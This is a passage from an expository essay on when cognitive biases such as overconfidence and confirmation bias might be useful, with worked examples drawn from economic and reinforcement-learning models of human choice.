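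Gossner and Steiner prove that a formula of this kind holds for choices in general:

L(p, q) = ∫ from p to q of v''(s) × (s − p) ds

Here L(p, q) is the average loss from mistaking p for q, and v(p) is the average payoff of someone who chooses with the correct probability p. The formula requires v to have a second derivative, v''. In the ticket example, v''(s) is how common the price s is. More generally, it measures how often the two best options are tied when the probability is s, and how quickly their values diverge as the probability moves away from s.

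The proof starts from the fact that the expected payoff from any fixed choice plots as a straight line against the probability. Someone who believes q makes the choices whose average payoff line touches the curve v at q. If the true probability is p, their payoff is the height of that line at p, which is v(q) − v'(q)(q − p). The loss is v(p) minus this payoff, and integration by parts gives the formula.

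Now suppose cheap tickets are more common than expensive ones, so that v''(s) = 2(1 − s). The true probability is 0.5, and memory is equally likely to add or subtract 0.2.

| Figure memorised | Figure recalled | Loss when recall is too low | Loss when recall is too high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.0630 | 0.0043 | 0.0337 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.0253 | 0.0147 | 0.0200 |
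| 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.0057 | 0.0270 | 0.0163 |

A buyer who memorises the truth loses more by recalling 0.3 than by recalling 0.7, because the good tickets that they miss are more common than the overpriced tickets that they buy. Memorising 0.6 reduces the average loss by about 18%. No other figure does better, as Gossner and Steiner's condition for the best figure confirms:

E[v''(q) × (q − p)] = 0

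The expression in brackets is the error in recall, weighted by v'' at the recalled figure, and E is the average over the noise. If the buyer memorises 0.6, the errors are +0.3 and −0.1, with weights 0.4 and 1.2, so the two products, +0.12 and −0.12, cancel out.

When the noise is symmetric, the best figure to memorise is above the true probability if v'' is decreasing around it, and below if v'' is increasing. (Gossner and Steiner's introduction mistakenly has "decreasing" in both cases.) Memorising the true probability is best only in special cases, such as when v'' is constant.

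The size of the useful bias depends on the noise. If memory adds or subtracts only 0.1, the best figure to memorise is about 0.52, which reduces the average loss by 4% compared with memorising 0.5. The direction of the useful bias depends on the choices people face. If expensive tickets become the common ones, so that v''(s) = 2s, a buyer who still memorises 0.6 loses 0.0337 on average, compared with 0.0200 for one who memorises the true value, 0.5.

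Gossner and Steiner use the formula to explain several biases that psychologists have reported. One is the illusion of control, the tendency to overrate one's influence over what happens. If talented people's choices usually have larger consequences, a person who is unsure of their talent has more to lose by underrating it than by overrating it. Another is the undue influence of first impressions. A firm that interviews two applicants in two rounds, and remembers the first round imperfectly, should exaggerate the difference between them in that round. If it remembered the second round imperfectly instead, it should exaggerate the difference in the second.

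They also explain overprecision, or too much trust in one's own information. Suppose a person chooses between several bets on the same yes-or-no event, with payoffs that vary independently. The bets tend to be closest in value when the event is about as likely as not. An error towards even odds therefore changes the person's choice more often than an equal error towards certainty, so it is better to memorise a probability further from 0.5 than the true one.

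This means that people should underweight small probabilities, whereas in Steiner and Stewart's model they overweight them. Gossner and Steiner suggest that the direction depends on whether the probability affects the payoff of every option or only one. Experimenters could test this, but it also means that the theory can support either bias, depending on which choices people usually face. Gossner and Steiner assume a set of choices for each example and do not measure how common such choices are, so the examples show how these biases could arise but not that they did arise this way.

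### When people allow for the noise

The ticket buyer's second fault, besides a noisy memory, is taking the recalled figure at face value. Suppose the true probability is always either 0.3 or 0.7, equally often, and the buyer memorises it correctly. With noise of 0.2 either way, the buyer recalls 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. A recalled 0.1 must have come from 0.3 and a recalled 0.9 from 0.7, while a recalled 0.5 could have come from either, so the best estimate there is 0.5. With the same ticket prices as in the table, a buyer who corrects 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.7 loses 0.0100 on average, compared with 0.0200 for one who does not.

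The buyer can do better still by memorising 0.2 instead of 0.3, and 0.8 instead of 0.7. The possible recalled figures are then 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and each can have come from only one true probability. The buyer can therefore always work out the true probability and act on it, losing nothing, even though the memorised figures are exaggerated.

Gossner and Steiner analyse a harder case, in which a person learns their exact chance of being talented but can later remember only whether it was "high" or "low". The person decides in advance where to put the dividing line, and later uses Bayes' rule to work out what the remembered word implies. Suppose that v''(s) = 2(1 − s) again and that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally common. The best dividing line is about 0.42. People who remember "high" should put their chance at 0.71, and people who remember "low" should put it at 0.21. About 58% of people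 end up with the higher belief, so most think they are probably talented. Although these people have lost information, they have no cognitive bias, because each belief is right on average for the people who hold it. The average belief across everyone is therefore also correct, at 0.5.

In *Risk Perception*, Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) study noise in how people perceive prizes rather than probabilities. In their model, a person repeatedly calls possible outcomes to mind and gets a noisy impression of how good or bad each one is. Suppose the person keeps the impressions of different outcomes separate and weights each outcome by its true probability. With enough impressions, the noise averages out and the choice is unbiased, even if some outcomes came to mind far more often than they occur.

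When a person has many impressions, bias remains only if they treat different outcomes as the same. Netzer and colleagues give the example of a traveller who is considering baggage insurance and distinguishes only between damage and no damage. Suppose nine in ten damaged bags involve a loss of 20 and the tenth involves a loss of 500, for an average of 68. If half the cases that come to mind involve the larger loss, perhaps because of an advertisement, the traveller will average them and expect a loss of 260. A traveller who distinguishes small losses from large ones will get 68 from the same impressions.

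Thinking often about unlikely outcomes can still be sensible. Netzer and colleagues show that when precision is limited, it is best to perceive common prizes more precisely than extreme ones. But precision matters only when a decision is close, and a gamble with an extreme prize in a likely outcome is usually obviously good or obviously bad. In close decisions, extreme prizes therefore belong mostly to unlikely outcomes, so people should spend extra time on those outcomes. This extra time is a way of collecting evidence, and it biases people's beliefs only if they fail to allow for it. The traveller who expects a loss of 260 has not allowed for it, and the resulting bias does not help them.

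The argument from noise therefore requires that people keep perceiving or remembering something imperfectly and keep failing to allow for this when they choose. Failing to allow for it is plausible in quick decisions, because correcting a recalled figure takes effort and some knowledge of one's own memory. It is less plausible when people have time to think and have often seen how inaccurate their memories are.

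### Overconfidence and weak will

A bias can also make up for another bias. In the best-known example, overconfidence in one's own ability makes up for weak will. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, assume that people give extra weight to the present by multiplying the value of everything in the future by a factor β less than 1. Because hard work is unpleasant now and its benefits come later, people do less of it than they earlier wanted to. If they overestimate what the work will achieve, they will do more.

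Suppose each hour of revision brings a student 10 units of benefit later, and e hours impose a total burden of e²/2 units now. The ideal amount is 10 hours. With β = 0.7, the student counts the benefit as only 7 units an hour and stops after 7 hours. If the student also overestimates the benefit by a factor of k, they stop after 7k hours.

| | Correct about the benefit (k = 1) | Overconfident (k = 1.43) |
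|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 1) | 10 hours, no loss | 14.3 hours, 18% loss |
| Impatient (β = 0.7) | 7 hours, 9% loss | 10 hours, no loss |

The loss is the share of the greatest possible net benefit that the student misses. For the impatient student, it equals (1 − 0.7k)². Overconfidence reduces this loss if k is between 1 and about 1.86, and removes it if k is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A student with k = 2 works for 14 hours and loses 16%, compared with 9% without overconfidence. The range is narrower for people with more willpower. With β = 0.9, any k above about 1.22 does harm.

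Bénabou and Tirole get the same factor of 1/β when they ask what people would choose to have their future selves believe if those selves accepted it without question. But they doubt that people are so easily fooled, because someone who habitually forgets criticism will probably notice that their memories are more pleasant than they should be.

Much of their article therefore concerns people who hide things from themselves and know that they do. Suppose that 60 people in 100 have a 0.3 chance of succeeding at a task and are told so, while the other 40 have a 0.8 chance and are told nothing. If everyone later forgets bad news and knows that they do, nobody can tell which group they were in, so all 100 put their chance at the average, 0.5. Sixty of them overrate themselves by 0.2 and 40 underrate themselves by 0.3, so the errors cancel out across the group.

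The 60 people with poor prospects may now work harder, which can help them if they would otherwise have done too little. But the other 40 may work less than they should, because they can't be sure they never received bad news. Bénabou and Tirole show that the balance depends on how the cost of effort varies across tasks. Self-deception leaves people worse off on average than honesty would if low and high costs are equally common, but better off if high costs are rare enough. People may also deceive themselves when honesty would be better for them overall, because they can't commit in advance to remembering bad news.

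A person with weak will sometimes benefits from ignorance alone, without any false belief or cognitive bias. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort now and success is worth 2 later, so the task is worth doing if the chance of success is above 0.5. With β = 0.7, a person does it only if they think the chance is above 0.71. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, an uninformed person correctly estimates it at 0.75, does the task and gains 0.5 on average. An informed person does the task only when the chance is 0.9, and gains 0.4 on average. This is another case in which a person is better off without evidence, even if getting it takes no effort.

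On some tasks, people with weak willpower do better with too little confidence than with too much. A student who only has to pass an exam may stop working early if they think they are good at the subject. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people sometimes play down their past successes. They also mention that people may enjoy thinking well of themselves, which is a separate reason to value a flattering belief.

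### Correcting one bias at a time

Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, asks whether you would be doing an overconfident friend a favour by teaching them to be more realistic. You may not be, as the student with β = 0.7 and k = 1.43 illustrates. Correcting only the overconfidence cuts the student's revision from 10 hours to 7, and correcting only the impatience raises it to 14.3. Either correction alone leaves the student worse off, while making both keeps revision at 10 hours.

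Correcting every bias you know about may not be enough, because others may remain. Besharov's model includes a third influence on effort, the regret or satisfaction people feel about how hard they worked. Suppose k is only 1.2, so that impatience and overconfidence together produce 8.4 hours of revision, and the wish to avoid regret adds another 1.6, bringing the student to the ideal 10 hours. An adviser who corrects the impatience and overconfidence without knowing about the regret will leave the student working 11.6 hours.

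Many combinations of these three influences lead to the right amount of work, so an observer who measures the biases but does not know the right amount cannot tell whether the student is making a mistake. Besharov uses this to explain why people might not correct their own biases. They may not know how the biases interact, they may already be making good decisions, or correcting them may take more effort than it is worth.

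These conclusions depend on what counts as a good decision. Besharov's standard is the effort an unbiased person would choose. Besharov thinks this standard is easiest to defend for overconfidence, which is a mistake about what effort will achieve. It is harder to defend for regret, because regret is unpleasant in itself and a person might reasonably want to avoid it.

Economists have suggested other pairs of biases that offset each other. Besharov cites a 1999 article by Matthew Rabin, in which people who would otherwise save too little save more because they overestimate how much they will spend in retirement. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* lists the argument that biases can offset each other among the highlights of a book that opposes government policies meant to protect people from their own mistakes.

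The theory of the second best does not, however, justify leaving every bias alone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that people who know another fault exists, but not its direction, should still correct the fault they can see. Suppose some unknown habit makes a student work either three hours too many or three hours too few, with equal probability. If the student has no other bias, the loss is 9% in either case. Overconfidence that adds three hours reduces the loss to zero in one case but increases it to 36% in the other, for an average of 18%.

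Lipsey objects that Ng's argument assumes each further step away from the ideal does more harm than the one before, which is not always true. In one version of the tariff example, the harm from each further increase in a tariff eventually gets smaller. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) again maintains that the effect of changing any one policy depends on the context. Ng's assumption holds for the student, whose loss grows with the square of the error. When the loss has this shape and nothing is known about the direction of any other bias, correcting the bias is the better bet.

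Justifying leaving a bias in place therefore requires evidence about the particular case. For overconfidence and weak will, a study would have to measure both biases in the same people and determine how much effort would be best for them. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1995 review by Mark Leary and Deborah Downs that provides much weaker evidence. It reports that people with high self-esteem persist more after an initial failure, but may also keep working on problems that have no solution. This is consistent with the idea that confidence can increase effort too little or too much, but self-esteem is not the same as overconfidence, and the finding does not show that people's overconfidence is the right size to offset their weak will.

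Gossner and Steiner describe two situations in which outside help could improve on a bias that was once useful. People may now face different choices from the ones that shaped the bias, or an adviser may know more about the decision than evolution could have taken into account. An adviser can also address impatience and overconfidence together. A strict deadline and an accurate account of what revision achieves could get the impatient student to work for 10 hours. Overconfidence achieves the same result only when k is close to 1.43, and it may also lead the student to choose courses that are too difficult.

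## Learning more from outcomes that confirm a choice

Noise can also affect the choice itself. A person may know which of two cafés is better and still sometimes walk into the worse one. Research on learning by trial and error has led some neuroscientists to argue that a form of confirmation bias reduces such mistakes, because it makes the better option look even better and the worse one even worse.

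### The task and the two learning rates

In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two symbols on a screen. Each symbol pays out with its own probability, which the person has to learn from experience. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In some versions, people see only the outcome of the symbol they chose. In others, they also see what the other symbol would have paid, so they cannot favour a belief by choosing which evidence to look at.

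Researchers usually model learning in this task with a simple rule. The learner keeps an estimate V of how often each option pays. After an outcome R, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the estimate moves part of the way towards R:

new V = V + α × (R − V)

The number α is the learning rate. With α = 0.25, an estimate of 0.60 rises to 0.70 after a win and falls to 0.45 after a loss.

A learner with confirmation bias has two learning rates. The higher rate, αC, applies to outcomes that support the latest choice (wins for the chosen option and losses for the other one). The lower rate, αD, applies to outcomes that count against the choice. A learner with equal rates is unbiased.

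The model also needs a rule for turning estimates into choices. A common one, called softmax, picks option 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂)/β))

The "temperature" β sets how noisy the learner's choices are. The learner nearly always picks the option with the higher estimate when β is close to zero, and picks each option about half the time when β is very large. In between, the learner picks the option with the lower estimate less often as the gap between the two estimates grows.

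### How exaggeration steadies a choice

Suppose one option pays 65% of the time and the other 35%, and the learner has αC = 0.35 and αD = 0.15. As long as the learner keeps choosing the better option, each win raises its estimate by 0.35 × (1 − V) and each loss lowers it by 0.15 × V. The estimate settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

0.65 × 0.35 × (1 − V) = 0.35 × 0.15 × V

On the right-hand side, 0.35 is the probability of a loss. The solution is V = 0.81, and the same method gives 0.19 for the option that the learner does not choose. Both estimates are wrong, and the gap between them is 0.625 when the true gap is 0.30. But at a temperature of 0.2, a learner with these estimates picks the better option 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a learner with correct estimates. (In practice, estimates move after every outcome, and an occasional choice of the worse option narrows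 the gap slightly.)

The same bias can also keep a learner from correcting a mistake. If early bad luck makes the learner prefer the worse option, that option's wins then count for more than its losses. The table shows the level at which each estimate settles, with the better option first.

| αC and αD | If the learner always chooses the better option | If the learner always chooses the worse option |
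|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| 0.35 and 0.15 | 0.81 and 0.19 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.17 and 0.83 |

With learning rates of 0.35 and 0.15, a learner who prefers the worse option values it only 0.11 above the better one. At a temperature of 0.2, this learner still picks the better option 36% of the time, which gives the estimates a good chance to recover. With rates of 0.45 and 0.05, such a learner picks the better option only 4% of the time, so the mistake can last much longer.

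Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, work out when a mistake can sustain itself. Let the better option pay with probability p and the worse one with probability q. If the learner always picks the option with the higher estimate, a wrong preference can persist only if αC/αD is greater than

√[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

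For options that give a reward 65% and 35% of the time, the limit on the ratio of the learning rates is 1.86. Rates of 0.35 and 0.15 have a ratio of 2.33, just above the limit, and rates of 0.45 and 0.05 have a ratio of 9. The limit rises to 9 when the options give a reward 90% and 10% of the time, and falls to 1.22 when they do so 55% and 45% of the time. A strong bias is therefore safest when one option is obviously better, but a noisy chooser also needs the least help in that case.

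### How much the bias earns in simulations

Lefebvre and colleagues simulated learners who saw the outcomes of both options in every round. Each option gave a reward with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, in steps of 0.1, for a total of 45 pairs. Some tasks were stable. In others, the probabilities reversed once or three times, or drifted at random. Tasks lasted from 4 to 1,024 rounds, and the simulations covered every combination of 19 values for each learning rate.

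In the stable task, the biased learner's main competitor was an unbiased learner that averaged all the outcomes it had seen, which is equivalent to using a learning rate of 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The averaging learner earned about 0.2% more than the biased one when choices were noiseless. When choices were noisy, the biased learner earned more, by 1.6% at a temperature of 0.1, 4.6% at 0.2 and 5.5% at 0.3.

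In the changing tasks, biased learners were compared with unbiased learners that had a single fixed learning rate. The best biased learner earned more than all the unbiased ones when choices were noisy, but had no significant advantage when choices were noiseless. The benefit also disappeared in the shortest tasks and when choices were so noisy that they were almost random.

The gains of up to 5.5% are a best case, because Lefebvre and colleagues used the best learning rates for each level of noise. The best αC was 0.15 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.35 at a temperature of 0.3, with αD at 0.05 in both cases. A person who doesn't know how noisy their choices will be can't match the bias to the noise. Lefebvre and colleagues cite a study that put people's average αC at about 0.15 and αD at about 0.05, and note that a bias of this size would reduce earnings in a changing environment if people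 chose accurately.

Exaggerated estimates may also save time. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated learners who weigh two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. A larger gap between the estimates led to faster decisions, and even a bias strong enough to cause more mistakes could increase earnings per unit of time. They caution that this benefit may not hold when mistakes carry larger penalties.

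### When only the chosen option's outcome is visible

Outside the laboratory, people seldom find out what they would have got from the option they turned down, but they can still learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes of the options they choose. Caze and Van Der Meer analysed this case in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (conference presentation 2010, full article 2013). They found that learning more from wins helps when wins are rare for both options, while learning more from losses helps when wins are common for both.

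The method used above to find where estimates settle also explains this result. Suppose one of the learner's two learning rates is three times the other, and the learner tries both options often enough for the estimates to settle.

| How often the options pay | True gap | Gap if the rate for wins is three times higher | Gap if the rate for losses is three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
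| 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

When wins are common, learning more from them than from losses pushes both estimates towards 1. Since no estimate can go above 1, the two end up closer together.

People do not seem to adjust their learning in this way. Lefebvre and colleagues cite two studies in which participants had similar learning rates whether rewards were common or rare. They doubt that natural selection would have left people failing to maximise their rewards, so they suggest that the theory may need revising. Perhaps people discount bad outcomes only when they are confident in their choice. That would fit a 2020 experiment by Valérian Chambon and colleagues, in which participants learned more from good outcomes after their own choices but not after choices made by a computer. But whether selection produced the best learning rule is in dispute, so assuming that it did can't count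 as evidence that the bias is useful.

### Could the learner just choose less randomly?

The softmax rule depends only on the gap between the estimates divided by the temperature, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the temperature. In the example with options that pay off 65% and 35% of the time, a learner with correct estimates and a temperature of 0.096 picks the better option 96% of the time, as the biased learner does. The learner with correct estimates does not tend to protect early mistakes. Its estimates are also useful for other decisions, whereas the biased learner, which values the better option at 0.81, would pay 0.75 for a turn worth only 0.65.

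Lefebvre and colleagues compared learners with the same amount of noise, and they accept that an unbiased learner with less noise could do as well as a biased one with more. They defend the assumption of fixed noise by arguing that choices based on value may be irreducibly noisy. People who can see the outcomes of both options have no need to experiment, yet their choices still vary. Lefebvre and colleagues add that our ancestors often had to decide quickly, which makes choices noisier.

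Even if the noise is unavoidable, the learner could keep correct estimates and exaggerate the difference between them only when choosing. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) describes a model called OpAL* that does this in the choice rule instead of in learning. A distorted estimate is therefore necessary only if the noise is fixed and the choice rule cannot be adjusted either, as with the animal whose rule for fleeing from snakes could not change.

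Whether the bias helps also depends on the type of noise. If a person presses the wrong button in one round out of twenty regardless of how far apart the estimates are, exaggerating the gap does not prevent those slips. According to Lefebvre and colleagues, the bias probably doesn't solve the problem of noise that affects the estimates during learning either.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, dropped the assumption that randomness in choice is fixed. They simulated populations of 1,000 learners over 200 generations. Each learner had separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, a level of randomness in choice, and a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices, all of which could evolve. The simulation ranked the learners in each generation by how often they chose the better option. The bottom 5% left no descendants, and the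 top 5% left two each. Learners saw only the outcomes of their own choices.

A tendency to learn more from good outcomes evolved in all 100 runs of each of six of the seven stable tasks. In the seventh, where the options paid 45% and 95% of the time, it evolved in only 36 runs. In tasks where the better option changed 31 times over 160 rounds, the tendency never evolved, and learners evolved to learn more from bad outcomes instead. Hoxha and colleagues explain that when the better option changes often, a loss is a useful sign of a change.

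The bias can therefore evolve under conditions other than unavoidable noise. But each learner's rates stayed the same throughout its life, so none could give new outcomes less weight as evidence accumulated, as the averaging learner does. The simulations show that the bias often outperforms other rules with fixed learning rates, which is a weaker result than outperforming unbiased updating in general.

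### Evidence that people have the bias

The main evidence comes from *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017), which reports two experiments with 20 people each. In some parts of the task, two symbols each paid half the time. In others, one paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, or one paid 83% of the time and the other 17%, and these last two rates swapped after 12 rounds.

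In the first experiment, participants saw only the outcome of their choice, and their estimated learning rate was higher for good outcomes than for bad ones. This could have been general optimism or a preference for evidence that supported their choice. The second experiment separated the two explanations by also showing the outcome of the symbol that participants had not chosen. They learned more from that symbol's bad outcomes than from its good ones. A model with separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes explained their choices better than a model with a single rate or one with separate rates for good and bad outcomes.

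Later studies found similar patterns. In *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*, the learning rate for confirming outcomes exceeded the rate for disconfirming ones by an average of 0.39 in adults and 0.27 in adolescents. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated the task used by Palminteri and colleagues with each participant's estimated level of noise. Most participants' learning rates were close to those that earned the most in the simulation at their noise level. However, the rates and the noise both came from fitting the same model to the same choices, so this match is informative only if the model is right.

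### Is it only a habit of repeating choices?

Researchers infer learning rates from people's choices. A learner with confirmation bias tends to stick with the same option, but so does someone who repeats choices out of habit, whatever the outcomes. If the model omits habit, researchers may mistake repetition for unequal learning rates. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), by Palminteri, addressed this by including a tendency to repeat choices in the model. The estimated confirmation bias shrank but remained significant in most experiments and overall.

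Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, argue that this correction is not enough. They fitted a model in which people repeat choices but have equal learning rates to data from ten published experiments. They then used the fitted model to simulate participants, and analysed the simulated choices with the combined model, which allows for both habit and bias. The analysis found a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment, although the simulated participants had none. In simulations of one common design, the error disappeared only after about 7,000 rounds, while such experiments usually have 200 to 400.

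Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which the bias measured in real participants must be larger than the false bias found in simulated ones. When the bias was measured as the difference between the two rates, it passed in five of the ten experiments and in the combined data from all ten. Of the two experiments by Palminteri and colleagues, the bias passed in the one that showed both outcomes but not in the other. Habit probably explains some of the apparent bias, but it does not explain all of it.

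The distinction also affects whether the behaviour is useful. In the simulations by Hoxha and colleagues, a habit of repeating choices evolved much less reliably than unequal learning rates. The habit did best in tasks with long stable periods. Whenever the task included reversals, the learners evolved a tendency to switch instead.

### Is it only learning that slows down?

An unbiased learner can also look biased. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated a Bayesian learner that starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely. It gives wins and losses equal weight, but its learning rate falls as evidence accumulates, from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/26 for the twenty-fourth. When Godara analysed the learner's choices with the standard model, which assumes constant learning rates, the results showed a confirmation bias.

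The reason is that falling learning rates also make people switch less often. After twenty outcomes, one loss barely changes the Bayesian learner's estimate, so the learner stays with the same option. A model with fixed rates can reproduce this only by giving less weight to losses on the chosen option. The averaging learner, which Lefebvre and colleagues used as an unbiased competitor, would probably fail the same test.

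Godara also compared models on the data from Palminteri and colleagues' second experiment, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The Bayesian model averaged 22.1, the confirmation model 23.3, and a model with a single fixed learning rate 24.6. The Bayesian model's small lead depends on the penalty, because the confirmation model fitted the choices more closely. Godara declines to conclude that people are Bayesian, and suggests that they may combine a smaller bias with falling learning rates.

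An earlier study, *Learning From Success or Failure?*, was similarly inconclusive. Participants performed the Iowa gambling task, choosing cards from several decks that differ in their gains and losses. In a simpler model of their choices, they appeared to learn more from good outcomes, but this bias disappeared in a model that allowed learning rates to change over time. The simpler model described 55 participants better and the more flexible one 54, so it was unclear which model was better overall. In the simpler model, a stronger bias was associated with worse performance, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from noise.

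Cecchi and Palminteri replied to Godara in *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates*, which re-analysed six datasets. Models with biased learning described people's choices better than Bayesian models or models in which learning rates fell over time but were not biased. The bias remained after Cecchi and Palminteri allowed for falling learning rates.

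Godara (2026), in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, objects that they applied a Bayesian model designed for stable tasks to tasks with reversals, where it was bound to do badly. Godara also objects that they tried only one way for learning rates to decline, whereas people may raise their rates again when they suspect a change. Cecchi and Palminteri fitted one set of learning rates to each person, while Godara estimated new ones for each part of the task.

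Godara defends this choice by reporting that people's estimated learning rates in one part of the task were almost unrelated to their rates in another. This counts against the view that confirmation bias is a stable trait. It could also mean that a couple of dozen choices are too few to measure learning rates accurately, which would make Godara's comparison of models less reliable too.

New experiments could help settle the dispute. Godara suggests adding a third option at the end of the task. Suppose people have learned about an option that pays 65% of the time, and then learn separately about one that pays 70%. People with correct estimates should prefer the new option, while those whose estimate of the old one has risen to 81% should stay with it, provided that they haven't overestimated the new one in the same way.

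Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task with four options. Two have a high average payout and two have a low one, and within each pair, one option's payouts vary more than the other's. People first choose between high and low options and see the outcomes of both. They then choose between options with the same average. Someone with confirmation bias should prefer the more variable of the two high options, because they chose it often and gave its best results extra weight. They should prefer the less variable of the two low options, because they usually rejected the more variable one and gave its worst results extra weight. A habit of repeating choices should produce neither preference, and someone who likes risk should prefer the more variable option in both pairs.

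Evidence for this bias also comes from tasks that do not depend on repeated choices between options. In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, participants saw uninformative cues about how painful or mentally demanding an experience would be. They learned more from experiences that matched the cue than from ones that contradicted it. A habit of repeating choices can't easily explain this result. But in these tasks the bias can't help by making noisy choices more stable, and it can make a false expectation persist after experience should have corrected it.

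## Seeking and trusting evidence that fits existing beliefs

Unequal learning rates are one form of confirmation bias. Psychologists also use the term for looking mainly where one expects to find support, and for giving contrary evidence too little weight. Hahn and Harris regard this discounting as a greater threat to accuracy than selective searching. People who choose a newspaper that shares their views can't fully predict what it will print, which limits how far their choice can skew their beliefs. Discounting isn't limited in this way, because people have already seen the evidence and can discount it whenever it contradicts them.

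### Discounting contrary evidence when confident

Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, simulated agents that had to decide which of two states the world was in. Each agent saw a noisy piece of evidence, made a provisional choice, saw a second piece and made a final choice. The unbiased agent followed Bayes' rule by adding the log-odds from the two pieces (the logarithm of how many times more likely each piece makes one state than the other). The biased agent multiplied the second piece's log-odds by 1 + b if that piece supported the provisional choice and by 1 − b if it contradicted it, with b between 0 and 1.

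This bias reduced accuracy at every strength of evidence. On average, unbiased agents were right 85% of the time and strongly biased ones about 77%. An agent with b = 1 ignores all contrary evidence, so the later piece never changes its mind.

Rollwage and Fleming then made the bias depend on confidence by replacing b with b × 2 × (c − 0.5), where c is the probability the agent assigns to its provisional choice being correct. With b = 1, an agent that is 90% confident gives contrary evidence a fifth of its proper weight, while one that is 55% confident gives it nine tenths. They based this on an earlier brain-imaging experiment, in which people weighed later evidence fairly evenly after uncertain choices but favoured confirming evidence after confident ones.

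The result depended on how well confidence tracked accuracy. Psychologists measure this with a ratio called metacognitive efficiency, or meta-d′/d′. It equals 1 when people's confidence separates their right choices from their wrong ones as well as the evidence behind those choices allows. At a ratio of 1, the confidence-controlled agent did about as well as the unbiased one. At ratios from 0.4 to 0.8 it did worse, because it was often confident when wrong and then resisted correction. At ratios from 1.1 to 1.4 it did better by 2 or 3 percentage points.

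A ratio above 1 requires extra information. People sometimes realise just after answering that they have made a mistake, and Rollwage and Fleming represented this with another sample of evidence that affected the agent's confidence but not its provisional choice. The unbiased agent never used that sample. With the evidence strengths they chose for a direct comparison, an agent that applies Bayes' rule to two pieces of evidence is right 83% of the time. If it also used the extra sample, it could be right 88% of the time, which is better than the biased agent's 85% or 86%. (The 88% assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the extra sample and the initial evidence, the lowest they simulated.)

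The bias helps because it brings in the extra sample indirectly. When that sample lowers confidence below 50%, the formula changes sign and the agent overweights contrary evidence. Rollwage and Fleming argue that ratios above 1 may be common, since people detect their own errors quickly. If so, people often have this extra evidence, but they would do even better to count it directly.

### Choosing a friendly source

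Research on how people seek evidence began with an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "numbers that go up by two" might test only triples that went up by two, and so fail to discover that the rule allowed any increasing numbers. Hahn and Harris point out that testing cases that fit a guess works well for many other rules. They add that when evidence is noisy, it is best to choose the evidence with the highest expected value, whichever side it is likely to support.

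Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, argue that the best source is often one that leans towards what a person already believes. They imagine someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and can choose among newspapers with different leanings. Each newspaper has an angle θ and each hypothesis k has an angle θₖ. If hypothesis k is true, the newspaper gives a positive answer with probability

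cos²((θ − θₖ)/2)

In their main example, the two hypotheses are 45 degrees apart. The table applies their formulas to a reader who will see one report and wants to minimize the chance of a wrong verdict. Here, a positive answer is a prediction that prices will rise.

| Reader's probability of a rise | Angle between the best newspaper and the "rise" hypothesis | Predicts a rise when prices will rise | Predicts a rise when they won't | Chance of a wrong verdict |
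|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.5° | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 23.5° | 96% | 68% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 4.9° | 99.8% | 82% | 8.4% |

The more strongly a reader expects a rise, the more the best newspaper for that reader leans toward predicting one. A reader who puts the probability of a rise at 0.9 gains nothing from the neutral newspaper in the top row, because a contrary report from it would lower the probability only to 0.80 and leave the verdict unchanged. The friendly newspaper is worth reading because its contrary reports, though rare, would lower the probability to 0.08 and change the verdict.

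Now suppose the reader sees several reports and can choose a new newspaper before each one. If p is the starting probability of a rise and δ is the angle between the hypotheses, the probability after n reports is

½ × (1 ± √(1 − 4p(1 − p) × cos²ⁿ(δ/2)))

The sign is plus if the latest report predicted a rise and minus if it did not. A reader who starts at 0.5 is at either 0.81 or 0.19 after three reports, whatever the first two were. The reader therefore has to remember only the latest report and the number of reports so far. But a reader who always uses the same newspaper has to count how many reports predicted a rise.

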